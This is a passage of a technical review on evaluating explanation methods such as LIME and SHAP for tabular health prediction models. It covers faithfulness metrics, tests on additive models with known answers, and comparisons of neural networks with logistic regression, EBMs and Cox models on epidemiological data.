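Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two scores that researchers developed for text. Both apply to an explanation that names a set R of important inputs:

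Sufficiency = F(x) − F(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x with R removed)

If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change little when the model is given only the inputs the explanation names (low sufficiency) and change a lot when those inputs are removed (high comprehensiveness). Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

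Health surveys can easily produce such reversals because many of their columns overlap. Suppose a network starts at log-odds of −4, adds 3 if a person reports diabetes or takes insulin, and adds 1 for smoking. A patient with all three has log-odds of 0. One explanation names only the diabetes column, and another only smoking. Keeping only the diabetes column lowers the log-odds by 1, while keeping only smoking lowers them by 3, so sufficiency favours diabetes. But removing the diabetes column changes nothing, because the insulin column still adds the 3 points, while removing smoking lowers the log-odds by 1, so comprehensiveness favours smoking.

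Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough without specifying what the explanation claims. A doctor who wants to know how the prediction would change if the patient were a non-smoker should test explanations by changing smoking alone. Someone who wants to know why the patient's prediction is above average needs a test that compares the patient with other people.

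### Stability and comparison with chance

Another common score measures whether similar people receive similar explanations. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the analyst alters the record by some small amount δ:

Max-sensitivity = max over small δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

A sensitivity score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A doctor would reasonably distrust a method that gives two nearly identical patients opposite explanations, as LIME can when their blood pressures fall on either side of a bin boundary. But a method that gave every patient the same explanation would get a perfect score and explain nothing. And if the risk a network predicts jumps at some value, a faithful explanation has to jump there too. The score has little meaning for yes/no columns, which can't change by small amounts.

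In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness and stability of explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its mean and uses the change in the prediction as the attribution. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost (boosted trees), not neural networks. For each dataset, they explained up to five people per outcome whom all three models had classified correctly, and up to five whom all three had classified wrongly.

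They then grouped the models by predictive performance. The table shows the range of the group averages for correctly classified people. The faithfulness estimate compares the attributions with how the prediction changes when columns are altered. Selectivity is a version of the deletion test.

| Score | Better if | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (−1 to 1) | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
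| Selectivity (0 to 1) | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation seems much better than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the estimate and ablation rely on similar changes to the inputs. The test therefore comes close to checking ablation against its own results. On selectivity, which removes columns cumulatively, the three methods score almost the same.

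LIME was the most stable of the three in most groups and the least faithful. Its settings may explain both results. It used a very narrow kernel and a ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the records carry little weight, so its explanations could have been stable because they contained little information. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets averaged about 93 columns, so some of its apparent instability was probably sampling noise that more samples would have reduced.

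More accurate models did not reliably have more faithful explanations. This is reasonable, since an explanation can correctly describe a bad prediction. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests several attribution methods on synthetic tables, similarly notes that when the explanation for a misclassified person credits a column of pure noise, the model may really have used that noise.

A seemingly good faithfulness score may mean little without a comparison to chance. In experiments with an ordinary tabular network, *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization* tested random numbers in place of attributions. On three synthetic tasks, the random numbers scored 0.58, 0.56 and 0.65 for faithfulness, while LIME scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.79, and SHAP scored 0.79, 0.62 and 0.86. SHAP's score on the second task was only 0.06 above chance,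 which is less than its margin of error.

Scores also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank correlation on which random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California housing data, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality data. LIME scored slightly higher on both, whereas KernelSHAP scored much higher than LIME on the faithfulness estimate in the 32-dataset benchmark. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that when the true attributions are unknown, such scores usually provide only a rough ranking of methods, not a measure of their absolute quality.

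### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often agree on little, so running several and trusting whatever they agree on may not help an analyst much when no score is decisive. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the columns in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

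Explanation methods can disagree even when all of them are correct. For the older smoker with high blood pressure, the attribution for age is 2.1 with gradient times input, 1.8 with integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline, 1.116 with marginal SHAP and 0.917 with conditional SHAP. All four values are exact. The first three methods rank age above smoking, but conditional SHAP reverses that order. With only three columns, this one swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

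Interactions cause some of these differences, because methods divide shared effects differently. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated columns alone can cause others. In its example, a variable that enters the model as a linear term gets different marginal and conditional attributions, as blood pressure does in the example risk model.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, gradient times input cannot confirm the simplest relevance propagation rule if the two are equivalent in the network. Two SHAP runs with the same unweighted background sample will also agree, but both will describe the wrong population. The majority result across methods mostly reflects whichever definition of attribution is most common in the software.

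### Explaining models whose answers are known

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by testing explanation methods on models that need no explanation. An additive model already states how much each term contributes, so its terms can serve as an answer key. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five methods this way:

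- partial dependence, read off at the person's own values;
- LIME;
- MAPLE, which fits a linear formula around the person with the help of a tree ensemble;
- KernelSHAP;
- SHAPR, the software for conditional Shapley values based on the work of Aas and colleagues.

Carmichael and Scheirer first generated 2,000 synthetic models by combining random mathematical operations. Their longer account of the experiment, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), adds that every column was independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. All five explanation methods became less accurate as the number of columns, the number of interactions and the number of columns in each interaction grew. KernelSHAP was the most accurate.

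Some methods could not explain many of the models at all, because they produced invalid inputs or ran out of computing resources. KernelSHAP explained 91% of the models, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. The larger models that LIME could explain were the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as columns were added.

The researchers then used real data to train additive models with spline curves, and additive networks with a small network for each term. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explanations and the true contributions. A distance of 0 means the two have the same proportions, 1 means they are unrelated, and 2 means they are opposite.

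| Dataset | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | KernelSHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS reoffending | Splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS reoffending | Networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO credit | Splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
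| FICO credit | Networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |

KernelSHAP is nearly perfect here, and LIME is poor on all three spline models. Averages also hide some very bad individual explanations. In the worst cases for the Boston spline model, partial dependence, LIME and SHAPR all gave several terms the wrong sign. A doctor who saw an explanation with this kind of error would believe a factor had lowered the patient's risk when the model had used it to raise it.

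An explanation can also add up to nearly the right prediction but divide it wrongly among the variables. If an explanation gave blood pressure all of the 3.4 difference between the older smoker with high blood pressure and the all-zero baseline, the total would be correct, although blood pressure contributes only 0.5. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the methods that best reproduced a model's output were not always the ones that best recovered its terms.

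KernelSHAP's success needs cautious interpretation because the test is tailored to how SHAP values are defined. In an additive model, a column's exact marginal SHAP value is its term minus the term's average. The researchers add that average back before comparing, since otherwise the test would count correct SHAP values as errors.

The test also doesn't check how an explanation splits an interaction between columns. When two columns share a term, it compares only their combined contribution. For the older smoker with high blood pressure, KernelSHAP would pass if it gave age and smoking a total of 2.092, however it divided that total between them. This split is the part of a SHAP explanation that readers are most likely to misunderstand. Because only the total matters, exact marginal SHAP values should pass even when the model has interactions, so KernelSHAP's growing error on the complicated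 synthetic models probably came from its sampling.

### A similar check on linear and logistic regression

Other researchers ran a related test in 2023 on 40 tabular datasets. They fitted linear regressions, logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat columns as independent within each class and multiply the evidence from each. A column's true contribution was its coefficient times the person's value in that column or, for naive Bayes, the column's share of the log-odds. They drew 5,000 samples for each LIME and SHAP explanation and measured the rank correlation between the explanation's scores and the true contributions, ignoring signs.

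Both methods passed on all the linear regressions. On logistic regression, LIME had the best average, but there were many failures. On a dataset of financial audits, the highest average correlation for any method was 0.075. On others, including diabetes data from Pima Indians, every average was above 0.7.

This contrast is odd because the researchers asked LIME and SHAP to explain the log-odds, and on that scale a logistic regression is as linear as a linear regression. The shape of the model therefore cannot explain why the methods passed on one model and failed on the other.

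The coding of categories may explain part of it. Accuracy on the classification datasets fell as the number of categorical columns rose, and the researchers one-hot coded these columns without centring them. Suppose a logistic regression has coefficients of 1.5 for age, 0.8 for smoking and 0.5 for high blood pressure. For a younger non-smoker with normal blood pressure, every value is 0, so the answer key gives 0 for all three columns. In the invented population, the correct marginal SHAP values are −0.60, −0.16 and −0.18, because each characteristic puts this person's risk below average. SHAP would score badly even though its values correctly measure something different, the contribution of each column relative to the average. Most columns in a telephone survey are categorical, like these.

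The deletion test and the answer key also ranked different methods first. On the logistic regressions, a method that shuffles one column at a time had the best average deletion score, while LIME was closest to the true contributions. This is direct evidence that a good deletion score does not guarantee that an explanation has recovered the model's terms.

LIME and SHAP explained logistic regression and naive Bayes more accurately on datasets with more correlated columns, although the earlier sections might suggest the opposite. But linear models apply the same coefficients to an impossible record as to a real one, so combining one person's age with another person's heart rate does not distort their predictions. A network can behave unpredictably on such a record, as Apley's simulations showed. A method can therefore pass every test on linear models and still fail on a network trained on correlated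 columns.

Some benchmarks compare explanations with the true importances in the process that generated the data, rather than with those in the model. In *AGOP-IxG*, LIME did well when the synthetic outcome was linear, but its rank correlation with the true importances was only 0.36 when few columns mattered and 0.23 when columns interacted. The correlations could be low because the model learned the wrong pattern or because LIME described the right pattern badly. Only a comparison with importances taken from the model can isolate LIME's error.

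### Errors that more samples can fix

Some of the failures described above are estimation errors, which occur when the software uses too few samples to estimate a quantity accurately. More computing time helps only with these errors. In other cases, the software estimates the quantity accurately, but it is not the quantity that the reader wanted or the test measured.

For the older smoker with high blood pressure, the exact marginal SHAP value of blood pressure is 0.320. An estimate based on n randomly drawn background people is typically off by about 0.24/√n, which is 0.024 with 100 people and 0.0024 with 10,000. The conditional SHAP value is 0.497, and adding more background people does not reduce the 0.177 difference between the exact marginal and conditional values.

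Carmichael and Scheirer's results contain both kinds of error. The columns in their synthetic data were independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values were identical in theory, and SHAPR's larger errors there came from estimation. The columns in the Boston data are correlated, so the two sets of values differ. SHAPR estimates conditional values but the answer key contains marginal ones, so some of SHAPR's error of 0.111 or 0.209 would remain even with unlimited data.

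LIME has a similar problem with curves. If a term in the model is x² and the person's value is 1, the term contributes 1 to the prediction. But the slope at that point is 2, so a very local LIME formula, multiplied by the person's value, credits the column with 2. Drawing more samples would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. In the 2023 tests, raising the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 made LIME and SHAP much less accurate on two datasets, which ordinary sampling error cannot explain.

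An analyst can usually tell which kind of error is present by rerunning each method with a new random sample. If a method's answers change between runs, it needs more samples. If two methods give stable but different answers, they are probably measuring different things, and the analyst has to decide which one the reader asked about. Attributions can also differ between types of model, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that more data need not remove these differences when the true pattern contains an interaction.

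People can deliberately cause explanation methods to give misleading results, as Carmichael and Scheirer note, and neither check protects against this. They also stress that their test can identify a bad method but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models.

Within those limits, an analyst can run the same kind of test on their own survey table before explaining a network. The analyst fits an additive model with a known interaction to the same columns, then explains it with the software, background sample and settings planned for the network. They should work out the correct attributions under the method's own definition, so that SHAP values are compared with centred terms. If the method cannot recover terms that the analyst can read directly from the additive model, there is little reason to trust its explanation of a network trained on the same data.

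## Direct comparisons on epidemiological data

Tests on models with known answers can show which explanation methods to distrust, but not whether a network is worth explaining. If a regression predicts a disease as well as the network, the analyst can use the regression and read its coefficients. Many researchers have compared networks with transparent models on health data, but few also examined the explanations.

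### Tobacco, alcohol and 28 kinds of cancer

Plate, Band and colleagues (1996), in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, examined whether flexible models find anything in cancer data that simple ones miss. Their data were questionnaires from 15,463 cancer patients in British Columbia, covering lifetime use of cigarettes, cigars, pipes, beer, wine and spirits. They dropped 5,901 patients with missing answers because they knew of no simple way to handle missing data in a neural network. That left 6,367 patients for fitting and 3,195 for testing.

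Each of 28 cancer sites was a separate prediction task. The study had no healthy people, so the controls were patients with cancers that the researchers did not suspect of being linked to tobacco, such as melanoma and prostate cancer. Some controls had colon or rectal cancer, which drinking can cause, so the comparison may understate the effects of alcohol.

Plate and colleagues scored the models by deviance, which is twice the cross-entropy summed over the test patients. They reported the percentage by which each model reduced deviance relative to a null model that gives everyone the average risk. Perfect predictions would reduce it by 100%, but no model gets close when illness depends heavily on chance. In the example risk model, predicting each person's true risk would reduce deviance by only 14.5%.

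The best model averaged the predictions of 18 neural networks, trained with automatically tuned penalties on large weights. It reduced the total deviance across the 28 sites by 8.3%, compared with 7.1% for a logistic regression that used only age and years of cigarette smoking. The second-best model was also a logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients.

The networks' lead was small but fairly consistent. They beat a stepwise logistic regression on 21 of the 28 sites, and Plate and colleagues calculated a 1.25% chance of a result this lopsided if the models were equally good. That calculation treats the sites as independent, but they shared many control patients, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

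Controlling overfitting mattered much more than the choice between networks and regression. A network with two hidden units and almost no penalty did worse than the null model. Choosing the number of hidden units by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data) helped, but the resulting network still did worse than the regression on age and smoking.

Plate and colleagues tested whether the penalties had prevented the networks from learning complex effects. They invented six more outcomes for the same patients, each combining a simple trend with one of three complex effects, in a weak or a strong version. One effect began at a low level of weekly beer drinking, which 4,334 of the 9,562 patients exceeded, and another began at a higher level, which 1,550 exceeded. The third was an interaction between years of beer drinking and years of cigar smoking, which affected 482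 patients. On these outcomes, the networks predicted about as well as a regression given the right formula, and considerably better than ordinary regressions.

This is good evidence that the real data contained no large hidden effects, but smaller ones could have been missed. In the example risk model, the interaction raises the odds ratio for smoking from 2.2 to 4.1, yet a logistic regression reduces the deviance by 14.3% without it and 14.5% with it. A test set of 3,195 people would probably not reveal this difference, although a doctor would care about the interaction.

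Plate and colleagues suggested using their networks to check whether a simple model was missing an important complex relationship. They did not try to explain the networks.

### Hundreds of comparisons with logistic regression

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. Neural networks appeared in 26 of them, nearly always with a single hidden layer. The reviewers extracted 282 pairs of AUROCs and compared them after converting each to log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)).

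They then separated the fair comparisons from the doubtful ones. In a fair comparison, the validation was sound and both methods had the same predictors, prepared in the same way. In the 137 doubtful comparisons, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the logarithmic scale, which would raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 fair ones, the average difference was 0.00. The margin of error was ±0.18, so for a regression with an AUROC of 0.75, the result is compatible with a machine learning average from 0.71 to 0.78.

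The regressions in these studies were mostly basic. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked for nonlinear effects, and 63 did not mention interactions. The datasets were also small for flexible models, with medians of 1,250 people and eight cases per candidate predictor. Christodoulou and colleagues could not tell how the results would change with more data, and their review predates tabular foundation models.

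Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that regression suits typical clinical tables because they are small and noisy, with few predictors and a yes/no outcome. They cite evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many cases per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. They think better data would improve predictions more than complex models would.

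Reviews of individual conditions have given mixed results. For obstructive coronary artery disease, *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* reports average AUROCs of 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.79 for deep learning, 0.75 for ordinary multilayer networks and 0.82 for XGBoost. For predicting which stroke patients will fail to recover even after doctors reopen the blocked artery, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports AUROCs of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

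Machine learning looked better in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery. It averaged 0.846 across only two studies, while regression averaged 0.775 across four, and the difference was not statistically significant. All these averages compare models that different researchers fitted to different patients, so they are much weaker evidence than a comparison within one dataset.

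### Childhood events in a known order

Most of this evidence comes from tables with one measurement per column. Life course epidemiologists also ask whether the timing of events matters, such as whether two adverse events in the same year do more harm than the same two a decade apart. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, simulated records for 100,000 people from birth to their sixteenth birthday, based on patterns in a Danish cohort. Each record had three fixed characteristics and yearly counts of three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES (for socioeconomic status) and Dynamic.

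The researchers wrote twelve rules that determined who got the disease. Some depended on the age at which events happened, and others on repetition, order or closeness in time. In the training data, they switched the outcomes of 10% of the cases and of an equal number of non-cases. They left the test data clean, so a model that learned the rule could score perfectly on the test.

They compared logistic regression, XGBoost and four kinds of neural network designed for sequences. The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged people who are cases, and recall is the share of cases that the model flags. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of people who are cases, and a perfect model scores 100%.

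The table shows the AUPRC for the most complex rule of each type, in per cent:

| Rule | Cases | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss events count for more at younger ages | 1.7% | 89 | 99 | 95 to 100 |
| Loss and SES events both occur for at least two consecutive years | 1.8% | 37 | 96 | 99 to 100 |
| A Dynamic event comes before the first Loss event, with SES events reducing the effect | 1.8% | 17 | 94 | 99 to 100 |
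| Loss and SES events occur within four years of each other at least twice | 2.5% | 45 | 98 | 60 to 100 |

No network was best throughout. The one that scored 60% on the last rule was nearly perfect on the other three.

On the order rule, logistic regression had an AUROC of 94% but an AUPRC of 17%. When a disease is rare, a model can have a high AUROC and still produce many false positives. About 360 of the 20,000 people in the test set were cases. A threshold that caught 90% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 324 cases and 1,964 non-cases, a precision of 14%.

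A weighted sum of yearly counts can give more weight to early Dynamic events and late Loss events, but it cannot represent which came first. An epidemiologist who suspected order mattered could add a yes/no column for it, and the regression would then do far better. Coupland and colleagues did not test an EBM or any other additive model with curves or pairwise terms. The 17% therefore measures what a basic regression loses when nobody has guessed the pattern, not what is lost by requiring a transparent model.

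### Whether SHAP can show an order

Coupland and colleagues next used SHAP to explain the models and compared the results with the rules they had written. The plots clearly showed the simple rule that Loss events counted for more at younger ages. They could also work out a basic version of the order rule from two individuals. One had a Dynamic event followed by a Loss event, and both events had large positive SHAP values. The other had a Loss event with no Dynamic event before it, and negative values for the missing Dynamic events outweighed the Loss event's positive value.

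For the order rule with SES events, the SHAP values often did not match the rule. In one network with an AUPRC of 99.98%, every Dynamic event had a negative SHAP value, although under the rule such events can only help to cause the disease. In many models, an SES event that should have lowered the prediction had a value near zero. Coupland and colleagues conclude that SHAP values often fail to match causal relationships even when a model predicts extremely well.

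Part of the difficulty is that attributions do not show the order of events. Suppose that a child has a Dynamic event at age 5 and a Loss event at age 8, and that a model outputs 1 if a Dynamic event comes before a Loss event and 0 otherwise. Compared with a child who has neither event, having only one leaves the output at 0 and having both raises it to 1, so each event has a Shapley value of one half. A model that required both events in any order would give this child the same values. The two models' attributions differ only for a child whose events happened in the reverse order, where both Shapley values are zero under the first model and one half under the second.

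The researchers' population plots made this worse. One summed each variable's SHAP values over all ages, which removed the timing, and the other summed each age's values over all variables, which removed the information about which variables were involved. Neither plot could have shown an order, even if every SHAP value had been exact.

Some of the apparent errors may also be correct. Coupland and colleagues object that the explanation of XGBoost assigned importance to several Dynamic events, although the rule refers only to the first. Suppose a child has Dynamic events at 5 and 6 and a Loss event at 8. If the event at 5 is removed, the one at 6 still precedes the loss, so the child remains a case. The exact Shapley values, again compared with a child who has no events, are two thirds for the loss and one sixth for each Dynamic event.

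The negative values are harder to justify. Under the rule, adding a Dynamic event can never turn a case into a non-case, so a model that computed the rule exactly for every possible record could not give a Dynamic event a negative marginal SHAP value. The software may have estimated the values badly. But the values could still be faithful to the network, because a near-perfect AUPRC only requires it to rank cases above non-cases. Its log-odds could fall with each Dynamic event in many other records, especially the unrealistic ones that SHAP creates.

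Deleting the Dynamic events from that child's record and running the network again would show whether the network relied on them in the right direction. Coupland and colleagues compared the explanations with the rule instead of with the network's behaviour, so their results do not establish that SHAP was unfaithful. However, the results show that a reader with an almost perfect network and its SHAP plots can still fail to learn how the disease arises.

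Coupland and colleagues suggest Shapley interaction values as a more promising tool, which could show a simple order of events. Sixteen yearly columns for each kind of event give 256 pairs of one Dynamic and one Loss column. In the simplified model, the pairs in which the Dynamic event comes first would have positive interactions and the rest would have none, so a heat map would show a triangle. Rules that involve SES events or repeated events would need larger groups of columns.

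### Heart attacks in a telephone survey

The September 2026 audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues used data much closer to what epidemiologists ordinarily work with. They compared ten models on 442,067 respondents to the 2022 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, 5.7% of whom reported having had a heart attack. They suspected target leakage in the dozens of studies of this survey that report an AUROC of about 0.89.

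Two of the 39 columns were especially doubtful. One recorded a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and the other a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order a scan because of a heart attack. The researchers fitted every model with and without these columns, and again with only 15 columns that a person could report without having seen a doctor. The table shows the AUROCs of six of the models:

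| Model | All 39 columns | Without angina and chest scan | 15 self-reported columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two columns lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The AUPRC fell much further, from 0.43 to 0.26 for the network and from 0.42 to 0.26 for the EBM. Much of the performance that earlier researchers reported therefore came from these columns rather than from the models.

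Some leakage probably remains, because a heart attack can leave people in poorer general health, make walking difficult and lead to more frequent check-ups. The 37-column version includes all three variables, and the 15-column version still includes general health. The outcome also covers only people who survived a heart attack, so none of these models predicts who will have one in the future.

Without the two columns, the EBM scored 0.0002 below the neural network and 0.0010 below the best model. Results varied by about 0.002 between random splits of the data, so these gaps are negligible. Before running the study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues had set 0.005 as the largest loss they would accept, and the EBM stayed within that limit against every other model. The result also held a year later, when a 34-column version scored 0.8395 on the 2023 survey without refitting, compared with 0.8401 for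 the network.

For a survey like this one, then, transparent models are almost as accurate as the neural network. Even plain logistic regression had an AUROC only 0.0027 lower. Data handling made a bigger difference. Adding synthetic cases to balance the training data, a common practice in this field, lowered the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.809. Applying the survey weights when testing on the 2023 data raised every model's AUROC by 0.020 to 0.022. The weighted sample has a larger share of younger adults, whom a model can easily rank below older people, which may explain the increase.

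But equally accurate models can learn different things. In the example risk model, dropping the interaction between age and smoking lowers the AUROC only from 0.7749 to 0.7743. Two models could thus differ by less than 0.001 in AUROC even if only one of them predicts that smoking is more harmful in old age. In the survey, the foundation models' AUROCs were within 0.004 of the EBM's, but the correlation between their predictions and the EBM's was only 0.83.

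Different treatment of the rare outcome may explain part of that low correlation, and it also affects explanations. The researchers trained most of the models with extra weight on the cases, so that cases and non-cases had equal total weight. With 5.7% cases, this adds about 2.8 to everyone's log-odds, and a person with an average risk gets a prediction of 50%. SHAP values on the log-odds scale would hardly change, because the increase is the same for everybody. On the probability scale, they would explain inflated risks. Refitting the EBM without the extra weight, or recalibrating its predictions, solved the problem.

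### Explaining a model that can already be read

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also treated the EBM's own ranking of the columns by importance as correct and checked how closely the post-hoc methods reproduced it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of column pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

KernelSHAP, applied to the EBM itself, scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The 37 columns form 666 pairs, so a score of 0.870 means about 43 pairs are in the wrong order, and LIME's score means about 125 are. Swapping the two least important columns affects the score as much as swapping the top two.

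The researchers also compared the ten most important columns on each list, using an overlap score that divides the number of shared columns by the number that appear on either list. LIME scored 0.45, and they describe it as misidentifying roughly half of the top ten. Two lists of ten that share six columns score 6/14, or 0.43, so LIME found about six of the ten.

The audit did not explain the neural network. Apart from the EBM, it explained only XGBoost, using TreeSHAP, which reached a τ of 0.884. That figure compares XGBoost's importances with those of another model, which may well have relied on the columns differently. The audit therefore contains no evidence about how faithfully SHAP or LIME would describe a network trained on this survey.

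Even for the EBM, the scores reflect both errors and differences in how "importance" is defined. The paper does not specify how the exact ranking counts the EBM's pair terms. Suppose one column has an importance of 0.10 from its own curve, while another has 0.08 from its curve and shares a pair term worth 0.06. The first column ranks higher if only the curves count, and the second if the whole pair term counts too. SHAP gives the second column half of the pair term for each person, so its average absolute value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.11. KernelSHAP could therefore lose points for disagreeing with the exact ranking even if it estimated the SHAP values correctly.

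The difference is probably larger for LIME. Suppose kidney disease adds 0.8 to the log-odds and affects 5% of people, while being male adds 0.4 and applies to half of them. The EBM's importances, averaged over respondents, are 0.08 for kidney disease (2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95) and 0.20 for sex. LIME's coefficients are close to 0.8 and 0.4 for everyone, so averaging their absolute values ranks kidney disease first. Both rankings are correct, but only the EBM's depends on how common each characteristic is. The survey has many yes/no questions about uncommon conditions, so this difference alone could cause many reversals in rank.

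KernelSHAP improved with more samples, so at least part of its shortfall was estimation error. LIME's shortfall did not shrink, which suggests that most of it came from LIME's definition or settings. Carmichael and Scheirer's test supports this reading, because KernelSHAP matched an additive model's terms almost perfectly when they compared the two under a matching definition. Bin Tareaf and colleagues are right that an EBM's ranking is exact and needs no sampling, but SHAP and LIME may have described the EBM more accurately than their scores indicate.

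### Using SHAP to design a readable model

Post-hoc explanations can also help build a transparent model. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, did this with the health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 3.9% had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, explained it with SHAP, and used the explanations to choose the terms of a Cox model.

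A Cox model is the usual regression for the time until an event. It multiplies a baseline rate by a factor that depends on the person:

rate at time t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ)

Each exp(b) is a rate ratio, which readers can interpret much like an odds ratio. The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs in which the person who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk. It has the same scale as the AUROC.

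The procedure removed 15 of the 59 candidate columns. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that remove fluid). The new Cox model had a C-index of 0.719, compared with 0.715 for a Cox model with all 59 columns and none of the added terms. The difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007) is probably real but very small.

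SHAP has a safer role here than in most health papers. Patients and doctors would see only the Cox model, whose coefficients show exactly how it computes each prediction. If a SHAP value were unfaithful to the forest, the researchers might choose a poor term and the Cox model would predict less well on the held-out patients, but readers would not get a false account of the final model.

An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes how the researchers used SHAP values to choose the model's terms. They dropped a column if its average absolute SHAP value was negligible. They added a curved term if the column's values and SHAP values had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. To find interactions, they split the patients by one column, for example at age 65, and tested whether the SHAP values of the other columns differed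 between the two groups.

These rules can give the wrong answer even when the SHAP values are exact. The correlation rule detects U-shaped effects but misses the curvature in effects that always rise. If a column is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and its effect is x², the correlation is 0.97, so the rule recommends a straight line.

The interaction rule can also indicate interactions that do not exist. In the example risk model, blood pressure has the same effect at every age, and its SHAP value is 0.32 for people with high blood pressure and −0.18 for everyone else. But high blood pressure is more common among older people, so the average SHAP value is 0.12 for people aged 60 and over and −0.08 for younger people. The test would detect this difference, and an analyst following the rule would include an interaction between age and blood pressure.

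False alarms of this kind may have been common. In the version that Yan and colleagues submitted to the journal in June 2026, the procedure recommended 221 interactions, and they wrote that the existing literature supported all of them. The published model has four interactions. The patients and the outcome also changed between the versions, so false alarms may not account for the whole drop. Support in the literature makes the recommendations plausible but doesn't show that they are right, because one can find some support for almost any pair of risk factors in older people.

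The earlier version also reports a C-index of 0.820 for the forest itself, compared with 0.805 for the plain Cox model and 0.815 for the Cox model with the recommended terms. Adding those terms closed two thirds of the gap between the plain Cox model and the forest while keeping the model readable.

The gains looked larger on two small public datasets but are much less certain. In an HIV trial with 1,151 patients, the recommended terms raised the C-index from 0.725 to 0.770, higher than the forest's 0.733. The test set had about 230 patients, of whom only about 24 would have died or developed an AIDS-related illness. The paper reports confidence intervals with no width (0.770 to 0.770), which cannot be right for so few events.

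The procedure was most useful when the table had many columns. Starting with all 409 columns in the Scottish records, Yan and colleagues removed 304, which reduced the Cox model from 423 parameters to 129. Its C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722, and its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

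## From explaining a model to conclusions about disease

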